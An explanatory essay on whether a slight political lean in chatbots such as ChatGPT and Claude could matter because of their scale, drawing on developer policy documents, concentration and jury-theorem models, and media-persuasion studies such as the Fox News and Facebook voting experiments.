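# Why deployment scale raises the stakes of small political leans in AI

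## The claim that scale makes a small political lean matter

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are programs that compose answers to whatever people type or say to them. People mostly use them for everyday tasks such as writing and coding, but they sometimes ask about taxes, immigration or elections. A chatbot has a *political lean* if its answers consistently favor one side of a political dispute, whatever the cause. Some researchers and developers worry that a lean too slight to trouble anyone in a single conversation could still matter politically, because everyone who asks gets answers with the same lean.

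Suppose a newspaper columnist slightly favours rent control. She gives the tenants' case a little more room than the landlords' and cites favourable studies first. If one in a thousand of her 200,000 readers comes to support rent control because of her, she has persuaded 200 people. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). If it had the same tilt and the same power to persuade, it would persuade more than 1.2 million people, even though each user would meet the same slight tilt as each of the columnist's readers.

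The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and the calculation makes the argument look stronger than it is by treating every user as someone who asked about rent control. The user count is real, though self-reported. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, tabulates OpenAI's public disclosures. Weekly users rose from 100 million in November 2023 to 400 million in February 2025, 800 million in October 2025 and more than 1.2 billion in 2026, a twelvefold increase in about three years.

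Head count is probably the weaker half of the argument. The other half concerns what readers know about a columnist. Her name is on the column, regular readers learn her politics and discount for them, and many of them chose her because they already agreed. The next page may carry someone who leans the other way. A person who opens a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet and then asks about rent control has made no such choice and may not suspect a slant at all. The smallness of the lean helps it here. Users would notice a blatant one and complain, and the developer would have to fix it, whereas a slight one can sit in the answers for months. (It may also be too slight to change anybody's mind, which is the obvious reply.)

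### How the developers put it

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) come closest to stating the argument outright in *Claude's Constitution*. The document describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. Claude talks with a large number of people at once, they write, so nudging them toward its own views "could have an outsized effect on society compared with a single individual" doing the same. They want to avoid excessive dependence on AI and a homogenization of views. Claude may still share views and say when something is false, but on contested topics such as abortion, they want it to withhold its own opinion by default, as most professionals who deal with the public do.

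Askell and colleagues write "could" and offer no measurement of the effect. Their sentence reads as a reason for caution, which is a much weaker claim than "chatbots are already shifting elections" and needs much less evidence.

In the same document, Askell and colleagues suggest imagining that 1,000 different users have all sent Claude the same message. Choosing a reply then looks more like setting a policy than making a single decision, which is why the comparison with an individual fails. Their example is a question about which household chemicals give off dangerous gas when mixed, but the reasoning also applies to political questions. If a friend frames rent control in a slightly loaded way, that is one remark, but a developer whose chatbot does so for every user who asks has in effect adopted a policy on how to present the issue, perhaps without knowing it.

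In a passage on when Claude should act on its own judgment, they add that its errors can recur across conversations and become harder to correct. It is debatable whether political leans become harder to correct. Nobody can change what a thousand columnists write all at once, but a developer can change a chatbot's answers for everyone by retraining the model or changing its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation starts). Someone has to notice the lean before the developer can correct it.

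The companies' other statements on political bias mostly give reasons that don't depend on scale. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says a model that unfairly favours some views fails to respect users' independence and fails to help them form their own judgments, an objection that would hold even if Claude had only one user. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) says ChatGPT should have no political bias "in any direction", because people can only use it to learn and explore ideas if they trust it to be objective. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public account of how its models should behave, does mention scale when it rules out using them for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for eroding participation in civic processes. But this rule concerns deliberate attempts to manipulate the public rather than a slight lean that nobody chose.

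If careful experiments showed that slight leans persuade no one, there would be much less reason to worry about an outsized effect on society. The arguments from independence and trust would still stand, because they don't depend on persuasion.

In its post on political bias, OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias, based on applying its evaluation to a sample of real traffic. This offers only limited reassurance about scale. The percentage covers all responses, including recipes and code, and OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to how rarely users ask politically slanted questions, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. The evaluation also excluded behaviour tied to web search. Even a tiny rate can produce many biased answers when the user base is this large. If each of 1.2 billion weekly users received just one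 answer, 0.01% would be 120,000 answers a week.

The estimate also has a subtler problem. OpenAI had one of its own models grade the responses individually. A grader working that way may well pass thousands of answers that each lean very slightly in the same direction, which are the answers the scale argument is about.

The five forms of bias that OpenAI looked for are still useful, because they give a concrete picture of what a tilt can consist of:

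- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the slant of the user's own question;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side more fully than another;
- refusing a political question without a valid reason.

Amplifying the user's slant is the odd one out. A chatbot that does it pushes left-wing users left and right-wing users right. That might polarise people, but so long as the pushes are equally strong it gives neither side a net advantage, and so it is not a lean in the sense defined above. (OpenAI found that they were not quite equal: emotionally charged liberal prompts pulled its models off balance more than charged conservative ones did.)

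### Leans that nobody chose

A model can acquire a political lean even if its developer has no political agenda. It first learns from an enormous body of human text, and there is no reason to expect that text to be politically balanced. The developer then trains it further on examples of good answers and on ratings, which depend on the people or programs that produce them. A preference for answers that sound kind, cautious or well-sourced could incidentally favour one side on some issues.

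OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that training can "inadvertently teach" behaviour that conflicts with the company's published intentions, and says that the company treats such cases as serious bugs. It adds that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Askell and colleagues likewise write that AI training is far from perfect and that a given version of Claude could turn out to have mistaken views. They also report that training on even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects, so a developer who adjusts how a model handles one topic might introduce a lean in its answers on others. Both documents show that good intentions do not rule out a political lean, but neither shows that these training problems have produced one.

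An accidental lean affects people as much as a deliberate one, but it is less likely to be caught, because there is no internal memo about it that could leak and the developer may not know it exists.

A *default chatbot*, which answers as its developer ships it with no instruction to favour a side, must still be distinguished from a *steered chatbot*, which someone has openly or secretly instructed to argue for or favour one. Both companies allow some steering. Askell and colleagues say that an operator (a business building a product on Claude) may switch off the default of giving balanced perspectives on controversial topics, for instance to provide one-sided material for debate practice. OpenAI makes objectivity a default that users and developers can override only with an explicit instruction, and it has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its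 own products, such as ChatGPT.

The scale argument strictly concerns the default chatbot, because that is the version with a billion users. Steered chatbots are far easier to study, since an experimenter only has to write the instruction, and studying them shows something about what the technology can do. But an experiment in which the chatbot was instructed to win an argument does not show what happens when someone asks a plain question and gets a slightly slanted answer.

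### What has to be true

The argument depends on five claims, and evidence can bear on each of them separately.

1. Default chatbots lean. There is some sign of it: Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models, though a perceived slant is not yet a measured one.
2. They lean the same way for many users. If the tilt depended on the wording of the question or the politics of the person asking, one user's push could offset another's.
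3. People consult them on politics. The total number of users says little about this. The relevant quantity is *reach*, the share of a population that consults a given source on a political question.
4. A conversation with a leaning chatbot moves attitudes. People may ignore the tilt or recoil from it, and many will already have made up their minds.
5. The movement lasts and does not cancel out. An attitude that has drifted back by election day changes no votes, and neither does one that a rival source has pulled back the other way.

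The claims multiply together. As a rough sketch, for a population of $N$ people,

$$\text{net people moved} = N \times r \times e \times p$$

where $r$ is reach, $e$ is the average effect on those who consult the chatbot, and $p$ is *persistence*, the fraction of the effect that remains after days or weeks. The average $e$ already nets off people who move in opposite directions, so the first two claims on the list do their work inside it. Rival sources are missing from the formula and would need separate treatment.

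In an invented example, a country has 100 million voters, and 10% of them ask a chatbot about an election. The chatbot moves an extra 0.5% of those people toward one side, and half of that movement lasts until the vote, which leaves 25,000 people moved. If any of these factors is close to zero, the result is too, however many users the chatbot has.

The example also shows a weakness in the columnist comparison. The 25,000 people moved are 0.025% of the electorate, which matters only in a very close race. Adding more countries to the user count raises the number of people moved, but not the percentage in any one country. Reach within a given electorate is therefore what sets a chatbot apart politically. A local columnist whom half the town reads might have more influence over the mayoral race than ChatGPT does.

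### How to measure a change of mind

The term $e$ is the hardest in the formula to determine, and researchers usually estimate it by experiment. They randomly divide volunteers into two groups. One group talks with the chatbot about a topic such as a ballot measure, while the *comparison group* talks about something unrelated or has no conversation. The comparison group shows how much opinions would have changed anyway, for example because of the week's news. The *persuasion effect* is the average difference between the groups afterwards. If 52% of the first group support the measure and 50% of the comparison group do, the effect is two *percentage points*, the unit for a difference between two percentages. To measure persistence, researchers have to ask the same people again days or weeks later.

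Any such estimate has a margin of error, which researchers usually report as a 95% *confidence interval*, the range of effect sizes compatible with the data. With 1,000 people in each group, the two-point effect above would have an interval of about −2.4 to +6.4 points. The chatbot might have persuaded a fair number of people, persuaded none, or moved a few the other way.

With this simple design, shrinking the margin of error to half a percentage point either way would take about 77,000 people in each group. But if ten million people ask a chatbot about an election, half a point is 50,000 of them. An ordinary experiment that finds no effect therefore cannot rule out one large enough to matter to a campaign, though it isn't evidence that such an effect exists either.

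Researchers commonly get more precision from fewer people by recording each person's attitude on a scale from 0 to 100 both before and after the conversation, which removes much of the variation between people. The drawback is that a "point" now means a step on the attitude scale. Moving everyone's support for a candidate from 60 to 62 is a two-point effect, but it might not change any votes.

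## Why one shared lean does not average out

Once rival sources come into the estimate of net people moved, the worry about scale splits into two claims that people often run together.

The concern about scale combines two claims. The first, illustrated by the columnist comparison, is that reach multiplies the effect of any lean. This is also true of a newspaper chain or a thousand like-minded columnists, so in this respect chatbots differ only in scale. The second claim concerns concentration. When one source has most of the audience, little remains to offset its lean.

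Suppose two newspapers have ten million readers each and lean equally far in opposite directions. Their net effect on a national vote is about zero, though the country may end up more divided. If one closes and its readers move to the other, twenty million people still read a slanted newspaper, but the slant now pushes all of them in the same direction.

### When leans cancel

Let source $j$ have a share $a_j$ of the audience, with the shares adding up to one, and suppose for now that everyone follows a single source. Let $b_j$ be that source's lean, measured by how far it moves its average reader: positive for a push to the right, negative for a push to the left. The average push on the whole population is then

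$$B = \sum_j a_j b_j.$$

Suppose further that the leans are independent of one another, and that each has a mean of zero and a variance of $s^2$. The variance is the average squared size of a lean, so $s$, its square root or *standard deviation*, is roughly the size of a typical one. The expected value of $B$ is zero, because no side has an advantage in advance. To find how far $B$ is likely to stray from zero, square the sum. This gives terms of the form $a_j^2 b_j^2$ and cross terms of the form $a_i a_j b_i b_j$. Independence makes the cross terms average out to zero, which leaves

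$$\text{Var}(B) = s^2 \sum_j a_j^2.$$

The sum of squared shares is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, economists' standard measure of market concentration. It equals 1 when one source has the whole audience and $1/n$ when $n$ sources split it equally. The typical net push from $n$ equal sources is therefore $s/\sqrt{n}$.

If $s = 1$, a thousand independent pundits with equal audiences produce a net push of about 0.03, while one assistant that everybody uses produces a net push of 1. Neither arrangement favours the left or the right in advance, but the single assistant moves the country much further in whichever direction it leans.

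This is why a small lean could matter. An assistant whose lean is a thirtieth the size of a typical pundit's would push the population about as hard as the thousand pundits combined. At a tenth the size, it would push about three times as hard. But the comparison depends heavily on the pundits' leans being independent, and they aren't, because real pundits read the same wire stories, went to similar universities and know each other.

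To allow for that, let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two leans ($r$ already stands for reach). The cross terms no longer vanish, and for $n$ equal sources the variance becomes

$$\text{Var}(B) = s^2\left[\frac{1-\rho}{n} + \rho\right].$$

As $n$ grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second stays the same. For a positive correlation, we can picture each lean as a part common to all sources plus a part specific to one source. Averaging cancels the specific parts but leaves the common part, the *shared lean*, which contributes $\rho s^2$ however many sources there are.

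If the thousand pundits' leans have a correlation of only 0.25, their net push is about 0.5. Adding another million pundits would barely change that, and the thousand pundits' leans offset one another no better than those of four independent pundits would. The single assistant's disadvantage therefore falls from a factor of about thirty to two. Anyone who argues that chatbots are uniquely dangerous because leans in the old media cancelled out needs evidence that they did.

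The same algebra applies to a single chatbot, with conversations in place of pundits. Its answers vary with the wording of the question, the user's politics and the randomness in how it generates text. Suppose the lean of individual answers has a standard deviation of 1 around an average of 0.05. No user could detect that average from a handful of conversations, and an auditor would need about 1,500 independent answers to distinguish it from zero. Over ten million conversations, the random part of the average shrinks to about 0.0003, but the lean of 0.05 remains.

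### Voters who rely on the same source

Political theorists encountered a version of this problem when they studied whether large electorates make good decisions. The Marquis de Condorcet argued in 1785 that if each voter is more likely than not to be right about a yes-or-no question, and voters err independently, then the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty. If each voter is right only 51% of the time, a majority of 1,001 voters is right about 74% of the time, and a majority of 10,001 about 98%.

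Independence matters here for the same reason it did with the pundits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that a secret ballot does not guarantee it. Two voters who never meet will still make the same mistakes if they saw the same misleading evidence. That evidence is a common cause of their votes, and common causes usually make votes positively correlated.

*Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) reviews several conditions under which the theorem still holds when voters are correlated. Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that large majorities still converge on the truth if the average covariance between voters is small enough. (Covariance is correlation before rescaling; for the pundits it was $\rho s^2$.) Pivato extends the result to many other voting rules, provided the average covariance dwindles as the population grows. It may not dwindle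 if a fixed fraction of voters believe the same source, however large the population gets.

Philip Boland's 1989 version, which Pivato also describes, adds an opinion leader. Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989), in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*, developed two models of dependence of this general kind. A short calculation shows what a leader can do. Suppose a voter would be right with probability $q$ on her own, but with probability $f$ she adopts the leader's opinion instead. When the leader is wrong, she is right with probability $(1-f)q$. A very large majority then gets the answer right only if that exceeds one half, which means

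$$f < 1 - \frac{1}{2q}.$$

If voters who judge for themselves are right 60% of the time, a leader decides the result once more than one in six voters follow that leader. If they are right 51% of the time, the threshold is about one in fifty. Above the threshold, an electorate of 100 million is only as reliable as the leader, because the majority always sides with the leader. Below it, the leader's mistakes do not change the verdict of a large electorate. A common source is therefore most dangerous on questions voters know little about, and it may be harmless where they know a good deal.

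Franz Dietrich and Christian List reached a similar conclusion in 2004 without singling out a leader. In Pivato's summary, if all voters draw on a small set of unreliable sources, even a huge population can be no more reliable than that set.

A shared source is not bad in itself. Estlund (1994) argued in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* that having an opinion leader does not settle whether votes are independent, and that under certain conditions deference can make the majority more reliable. But *Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) shows that Condorcet's result can fail even when the leader's opinions are reliable, because people who follow the same leader cast correlated votes.

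The jury theorems apply only partly to politics because they assume the question has a correct answer. Whether rent control reduces construction has one, at least in principle, but whether tenants or landlords should bear the cost of a housing shortage may not. The arithmetic of cancelling leans applies to both kinds of question, because it concerns how far people move from the views they would otherwise have held, whether or not those views were correct.

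### Opinions that pass from person to person

The argument so far has left out conversation between people. Conversation might dilute the influence of a common source, since people also hear from friends with other ideas.

In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) model a society in which each person starts with an estimate of some unknown quantity, equal to the truth plus an independent error that is zero on average. In each round, everyone replaces their estimate with a weighted average of the estimates of the people they listen to. They are naive because they don't check whether they are hearing the same information twice. Under mild conditions they reach a consensus, which is an average of the starting estimates weighted by each person's influence. As the society grows, the consensus approaches the truth if and only if the largest weight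 shrinks to zero.

The concentration result also applies here, with influence in place of audience share. If person $i$ has influence $w_i$ and all errors have the same variance, the variance of the consensus is that variance times $\sum_i w_i^2$. This sum lies between the square of the largest weight and the largest weight itself, so the sum and the largest weight go to zero together. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) reaches the same condition in a model where people form their opinions one after another, and calls the danger of undue influence a recurring insight in this research.

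A person's influence depends on their place in the network. Golub and Jackson note that when all attention is mutual and everyone divides it equally, a person's influence is proportional to their number of links. Suppose everyone exchanges views with nine friends and one common source. The source then has one eleventh of the total influence, about 9%, whether the society has a thousand members or a billion. Each friend's influence, however, shrinks toward zero as the society grows.

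It is generous to assume that attention is mutual when the source is a chatbot, because its underlying model stays fixed between updates. If the common source's view never changes and everyone gives it 10% of their attention, the average gap between the public and the source shrinks by a tenth each round. After seven rounds the public has moved more than halfway to the source, and eventually it agrees with the source completely. In this model, talking to friends spreads the source's influence, because those friends also listen to it.

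Golub and Jackson offer their model as a benchmark and describe it as rigid, since the weights people put on others never change. It isn't a forecast, because real people stick to old opinions, stop listening to those they distrust and don't average indefinitely. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) relaxes the assumption that everyone starts with an opinion, and finds that the outcome can then reflect only a fraction of the available information, even in networks that would otherwise reach the truth. This may be the more realistic case for an obscure ballot measure.

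Golub and Jackson prove that society also fails to reach the truth if everyone gives at least some minimum attention, directly or through others, to a group of bounded size. Replacing one dominant assistant with four would therefore reduce the problem but not remove it. But society may miss the truth by very little. *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds in an endogenous opinion dynamics* (2013) notes that an excessively influential person does no harm if that person is accurate enough. The damage is influence multiplied by error, so a dominant source with a tiny lean produces a tiny shared error. Whether that error matters depends on magnitudes that the theorem does not provide.

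### From audience to attention

Most people follow several news sources, and those who follow the same one do not rely on it equally. *Media Power* (Prat, 2018) accounts for both facts in its upper bound on how far a news organisation could sway an election through biased reporting.

Prat's central quantity is *attention share*. A voter who follows four sources gives each a quarter of her attention, and a source's attention share is the average of these fractions over all voters, counting zero for those who don't follow it. Attention share can differ greatly from reach, the percentage of voters who follow a source at all. In an example from the paper's 2015 working version, half of all voters follow a website and 30% follow a television channel. The website's users have several other sources, so its attention share is 15%. Most of the channel's viewers follow nothing else, so its share is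 25%. The channel therefore has more scope to mislead, even though the website reaches more voters.

To get from attention to votes, Prat imagines the worst. An "evil media owner" wants candidate A to win and reports only news that favours A. Voters suspect nothing and never switch to another source. In the simplest case each voter remembers a single news item and votes accordingly. With honest media, candidate B would get a vote share of $\sigma$. Under the evil owner, an item comes from the biased source with probability $a$ and always favours A; otherwise it comes from an honest source and favours A with probability $1-\sigma$. So A's vote share is

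$$a + (1-a)(1-\sigma),$$

which is at least one half as long as $\sigma$ is no more than $1/[2(1-a)]$. The largest honest margin that the owner can overturn, $2\sigma - 1$, is therefore

$$\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

A source with 20% of attention could overturn a 25-point margin, and one with half could decide any election. By Prat's figures for 2012, News Corp, which owned Fox News and *The Wall Street Journal*, could have overturned a 22-point margin, which is larger than the margin in almost every US presidential election.

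These markets looked competitive by the usual measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Prat cites scores of 545 for US radio, 253 for television stations and 191 for daily newspapers, all far below the 1,500 under which the Department of Justice classed an industry as unconcentrated. He blames the way these indices define a market, because they treat radio, television and newspapers separately while many voters get all their political news from one or two television networks. The threshold is also a poor guide to politics because an industry competitive enough to keep prices down can still leave a substantial lean. A score of 1,500 is a sum of squared shares of 0.15, which in the pundit model leaves a typical net push of nearly 0.4, more than ten times that of a thousand equal sources.

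The bound is very far from a prediction. Prat calibrates it to an estimate that Fox News raised the Republican vote share by up to 0.7 points in areas where it arrived before the 2000 election. This implies that 91.5% of voters are immune to slanted coverage and the other 8.5% are naive, which gives News Corp about a 9% chance of swinging a presidential election. But a different estimate of Fox's influence, which he mentions in a footnote, would make more than 80% of voters naive, so the naive share depends heavily on which study of persuasion one trusts.

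Prat and Patrick Kennedy later studied other countries. Columbia Business School's *who controls votes* reports that in all 36 countries in their study, at least one media organisation had an attention share of 8% or more. If a quarter of voters were naive, that organisation could move 1% of the vote.

A slight lean is much weaker than an evil owner's bias. Prat's model can represent one because it lets a source suppress only some of the unfavourable news. If the source drops a fraction $\ell$ of the items that favour B, the bound becomes $a\ell/(1-a\ell)$. Even if every voter were naive, a source with 20% of attention that drops one such item in twenty could overturn a margin of only about one point, compared with 25 if it dropped them all. If only 8.5% of voters were naive, the figure would fall below a tenth of a point. This seems to be the right way to apply Prat's work to default chatbots,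 and it makes his headline numbers much less alarming. The effect still scales with attention share, so a lean that is negligible at 2% of attention has ten times the effect at 20%.

### Adding an assistant to the old media

Chatbots are joining existing pundits, most of whom will keep commenting. Suppose an assistant takes a share of everyone's attention, a thousand pundits split the rest equally, and the assistant's lean is typical in size and unrelated to theirs. The net push on the audience then depends heavily on whether the pundits already lean the same way.

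| Assistant's share of attention | Net push if pundits are independent | Net push if pundits' leans correlate at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With independent pundits, an assistant that takes only a tenth of attention triples the net push, and above that share its lean determines almost all of the push. With correlated pundits, the assistant at first reduces the net push, because it adds an independent voice to a crowd that behaves like four independent pundits. The net push is larger than it was without the assistant only once the assistant takes more than about 40% of attention. Prat makes the same point about the press when he says that a right-wing source may improve matters if the others lean left.

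That benefit disappears if the assistant's lean came from the pundits, which is quite possible because it was trained on human writing. If its lean correlates with theirs at the same 0.25, then at 20% of attention the net push is 0.53, slightly higher than without the assistant. So whether people's other sources differ from the assistant matters more than whether people hear other sources at all.

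Competition between assistants has a similar limit. If a monopoly's net push is 1, three assistants with 60%, 25% and 15% of all users and independent leans would produce a net push of 0.67. If their leans correlated at 0.5, it would be 0.85. Audits are needed to find out whether real chatbots lean alike. The correlation could also be negative, for instance if companies courted users of different politics. Two equally popular assistants with exactly opposite leans would cancel out in the national total, as the two newspapers did, but each user would still get a one-sided answer.

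## What earlier mass media show about small effects on many people

How much a slanted source sways its audience is an empirical question, and researchers were studying it long before chatbots existed. The main difficulty is that people choose their media. Fox News viewers vote Republican more often than other Americans, but many of them would do so without the channel. To isolate its effect, researchers have to find people who got the channel, or didn't, more or less by chance.

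### Fox News, town by town

*The Fox News Effect* (2007), by DellaVigna and Kaplan, uses an accident of the American cable industry that brought the Fox News Channel to neighbouring towns in different years. Rupert Murdoch launched the channel in October 1996, with political coverage to the right of the other main television networks. Cable systems had limited room, so Fox had to persuade cable companies to carry it, often in place of another channel. By November 2000 it was available in about a fifth of the 9,256 towns in the study. AT&T Broadband, which had bought a company that signed with Fox early, carried the channel in 32.5% of its towns, while Adelphia, which signed late, carried it in 7.5%.

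DellaVigna and Kaplan found that between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in towns without it. About 35% of households could receive the channel, so the effect nationwide was 0.15 to 0.2 points, or about 200,000 votes. The effect is small compared with the 3.5-point shift in the same towns between the two elections. But George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes, and DellaVigna and Kaplan think Fox News was likely decisive.

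Fox does not seem to have simply gone to towns that were already moving right. Having Fox in 2000 did not predict how a town's vote changed between 1988 and 1992, or between 1992 and 1996, before the channel existed. Republican candidates for the Senate also gained 0.7 points, although Fox gave most of those races little coverage, so viewers seem to have picked up a general outlook and not just a liking for Bush. The effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels, which fits the idea that competing sources weaken the effect of a lean.

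The effect also did not shrink between 2000 and 2004. It should have faded as Fox's slant became common knowledge if viewers had discounted for it, the way the columnist's regular readers discount for her politics. Viewers apparently did not discount enough.

Estimates of how many viewers changed their vote depend on who counts as a viewer. In one survey, about 17% of people said they had watched Fox in the past week, but only 3.5% recorded watching for a full half hour in their viewing diaries. Dividing the gain in votes by the larger audience implies that Fox persuaded 3% to 8% of its non-Republican viewers, while using the smaller audience implies 11% to 28%. The effect on a whole town is therefore much better known than the effect per viewer, which is needed to apply the result to a medium with a different audience.

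The study's main weakness is its record of which towns had Fox. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, checked that record against more accurate data from Nielsen, the audience-measurement company. Nearly 40% of the places that DellaVigna and Kaplan had counted as lacking Fox actually had it. With the corrected data, the estimate falls by roughly half, to between 0.26 and 0.36 points. Correcting random mistakes of this kind would normally raise the estimate, so perhaps the mistakes weren't random. DellaVigna and Kaplan also acknowledge that an earlier draft of their paper found no effect. The corrected data still show an effect, but the finding is clearly sensitive to the data used.

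### Two and a half minutes a week

By the mid-2000s almost every cable subscriber could get Fox News, so researchers could no longer compare people who had it with people who didn't. Martin and Yurukoglu used differences in its channel number instead. The old broadcast networks have low numbers, and people who finish a programme on one of them tend to look for something else nearby, so a channel draws more viewers at position 25 than at 65. Fox's position in each town depended largely on when the local cable system had upgraded its equipment and which slots were free.

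A typical difference in Fox's channel position (one standard deviation) meant about 2.5 extra minutes of Fox viewing a week. Among voters who watched because of the channel's position, those minutes raised the Republican presidential vote share by 0.3 percentage points. The channel's position did not predict how a county had voted in 1996, or how much Fox was watched by local satellite subscribers, who all had the same national line-up. The corresponding estimate for MSNBC, which had a much smaller audience, was close to zero and very imprecise.

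The 0.3-point estimate applies only to people who watch a channel more because of its position in the lineup, and who may be easier to persuade than the average voter. The evidence is also weaker when the comparison is limited to places in the same county.

Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model in which viewers' opinions move towards those of the channels they watch, and viewers increasingly prefer channels that match their opinions. In this model, removing Fox from cable would have cut the Republican vote share by 0.46 percentage points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The effect grows because Fox's audience grew and its slant became more conservative. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that the later swings were larger than he and Martin had expected. Nobody observed an election without Fox, and the 2008 figure depends on how the model adds up the effects of years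 of viewing, so it deserves much less weight than the 0.3-point estimate.

Another of their simulations is closer to the case of a slight lean. MSNBC became more liberal from about 2006. Giving it the same slant as CNN would have changed the Republican vote in 2008 by only 0.09 points, whereas Fox's effect in the same model is more than six points. MSNBC's effect was small partly because few people watched it and partly because it was only slightly to the left of CNN.

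The model also shows a trade-off between slant and audience size. All three news channels would have drawn their largest audiences with a fairly centrist slant. By 2008 Fox was already so far to the right that moving further would have reduced the Republican vote, because the effect of losing liberal viewers would have outweighed the extra persuasion of those who stayed. The loss of viewers thus puts some limit on how much an owner can gain from a heavy slant, but not from one too slight for viewers to notice.

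Common ownership would remove another limit. Martin and Yurukoglu calculated a worst case, like Prat's evil owner, in which an owner switches from the slant that most helps one party to the slant that most helps the other. An owner of CNN alone could have moved the 2008 vote by 18.6 points this way, and an owner of all three channels could have moved it by 28.9.

### One message to 61 million people

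Cable studies rely on accidental variation, but Facebook ran a true experiment on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, randomly assigned every American adult who opened the site to one of three groups. About 60 million saw a message at the top of their feed that encouraged them to vote, with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked it. About 611,000 saw the same message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message.

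Bond and colleagues matched 6.3 million of these users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among those who saw their friends' faces than among those who saw nothing. The message without faces made no measurable difference. Scaling up from the states with usable records gives a direct effect of about 60,000 additional votes. This estimate is probably low, because it assumes no effect on users the researchers could not find in the records.

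The message also led an estimated 280,000 close friends of people who saw it to vote. A user's chance of voting rose by about 0.22 percentage points for each close friend who received the message, and users had about ten close friends on average. The total of 340,000 additional votes equaled 0.14% of the voting-age population.

The experiment included 61 million people, but the size of its smallest group limited its precision. About one user in ten could be found in the records, which left some 60,000 people who had seen no message. The 95% confidence interval for the direct effect therefore runs from about 0.06 to 0.72 points. The indirect effect, which makes up most of the total, is even less certain because it depends on a definition of "close friend" that Bond and colleagues call arbitrary.

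Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, reported a repeat of the 2010 experiment during the 2012 presidential election. Turnout was 74.08% among users assigned to the full treatment and 73.91% among those assigned to none, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010 gave a clearer estimate of 0.24 points, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.44, which only just clears the usual threshold for significance. Jones and colleagues estimated that the treatment added 90,000 votes directly and 180,000 through friends. The direct gain was larger than in 2010 despite the smaller effect per person, because Facebook had more users.

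Both experiments concern turnout, which is much easier to change than a person's choice of candidate. The message favoured no party, so it would have helped one side only if Facebook had shown it mainly to that side's supporters, or if they had responded more than the other side's. Still, the experiments show that an effect of a fraction of a percentage point can be real and amount to tens of thousands of votes, and that an experiment of ordinary size would miss it.

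### Campaigns that persuade almost nobody

Political campaigns, which spend billions of dollars on small pushes to many people, offer little evidence that such pushes reliably add up. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising with nine new studies of door-to-door canvassing. In the earlier experiments, contact within two months of a general election moved the vote by an average of 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800, with a confidence interval of −0.29 to 0.55. Kalla and Broockman consider the best estimate to be zero.

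The campaign contact in these experiments seems to have had little effect. The experiments mostly rule out the possibility that campaigns do persuade people but cancel each other out, as the two newspapers with opposite leans did. They randomised individual voters, and an opposing campaign has no way of knowing which voters were in the treatment group, so it cannot aim its reply at them.

Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that by the last weeks of a general election, voters have heard the arguments they care to hear, and the party label on the ballot settles the rest. The explanation makes predictions about timing, which they could test in four campaigns:

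| Campaign | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured near the election | Contact near the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature | +3.0 points | −0.7 | +1.6 |
| Television, Rick Perry for governor | +5.4 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Canvassing, US Senate in Ohio, 2016 | +5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislature, 2015 | +5.8 | +1.9 | not measured |

Only the effects in the first column are statistically distinguishable from zero. Early persuasion faded before anyone voted, and the effect of Perry's advertisements was gone within a week. In the earlier formula, $e$ was fairly large and $p$ was close to zero. An experimenter who measured opinions only at the end of the conversation would have found the effect but missed that it faded.

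Campaigns did better when voters had no party label to rely on. Contact in ballot-measure campaigns moved the vote by about 3.2 points on average. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary, the canvassers moved support by about 11 points, so incompetence does not explain their poor results in general elections.

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) reached a similar conclusion about television advertising in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*. During the 2016 presidential campaign, they ran 59 survey experiments with about 34,000 people, who watched either real campaign advertisements or an unrelated one. On average, the campaign advertisements moved ratings of a candidate by about 0.05 on a five-point scale and voting intentions by about 0.7 percentage points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.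 The effects hardly varied with the advertisement, its sponsor, the viewer or the stage of the campaign. Participants answered questions right after one or two viewings, so the experiments did not measure the effect of months of repetition or how much of even this small effect would have lasted.

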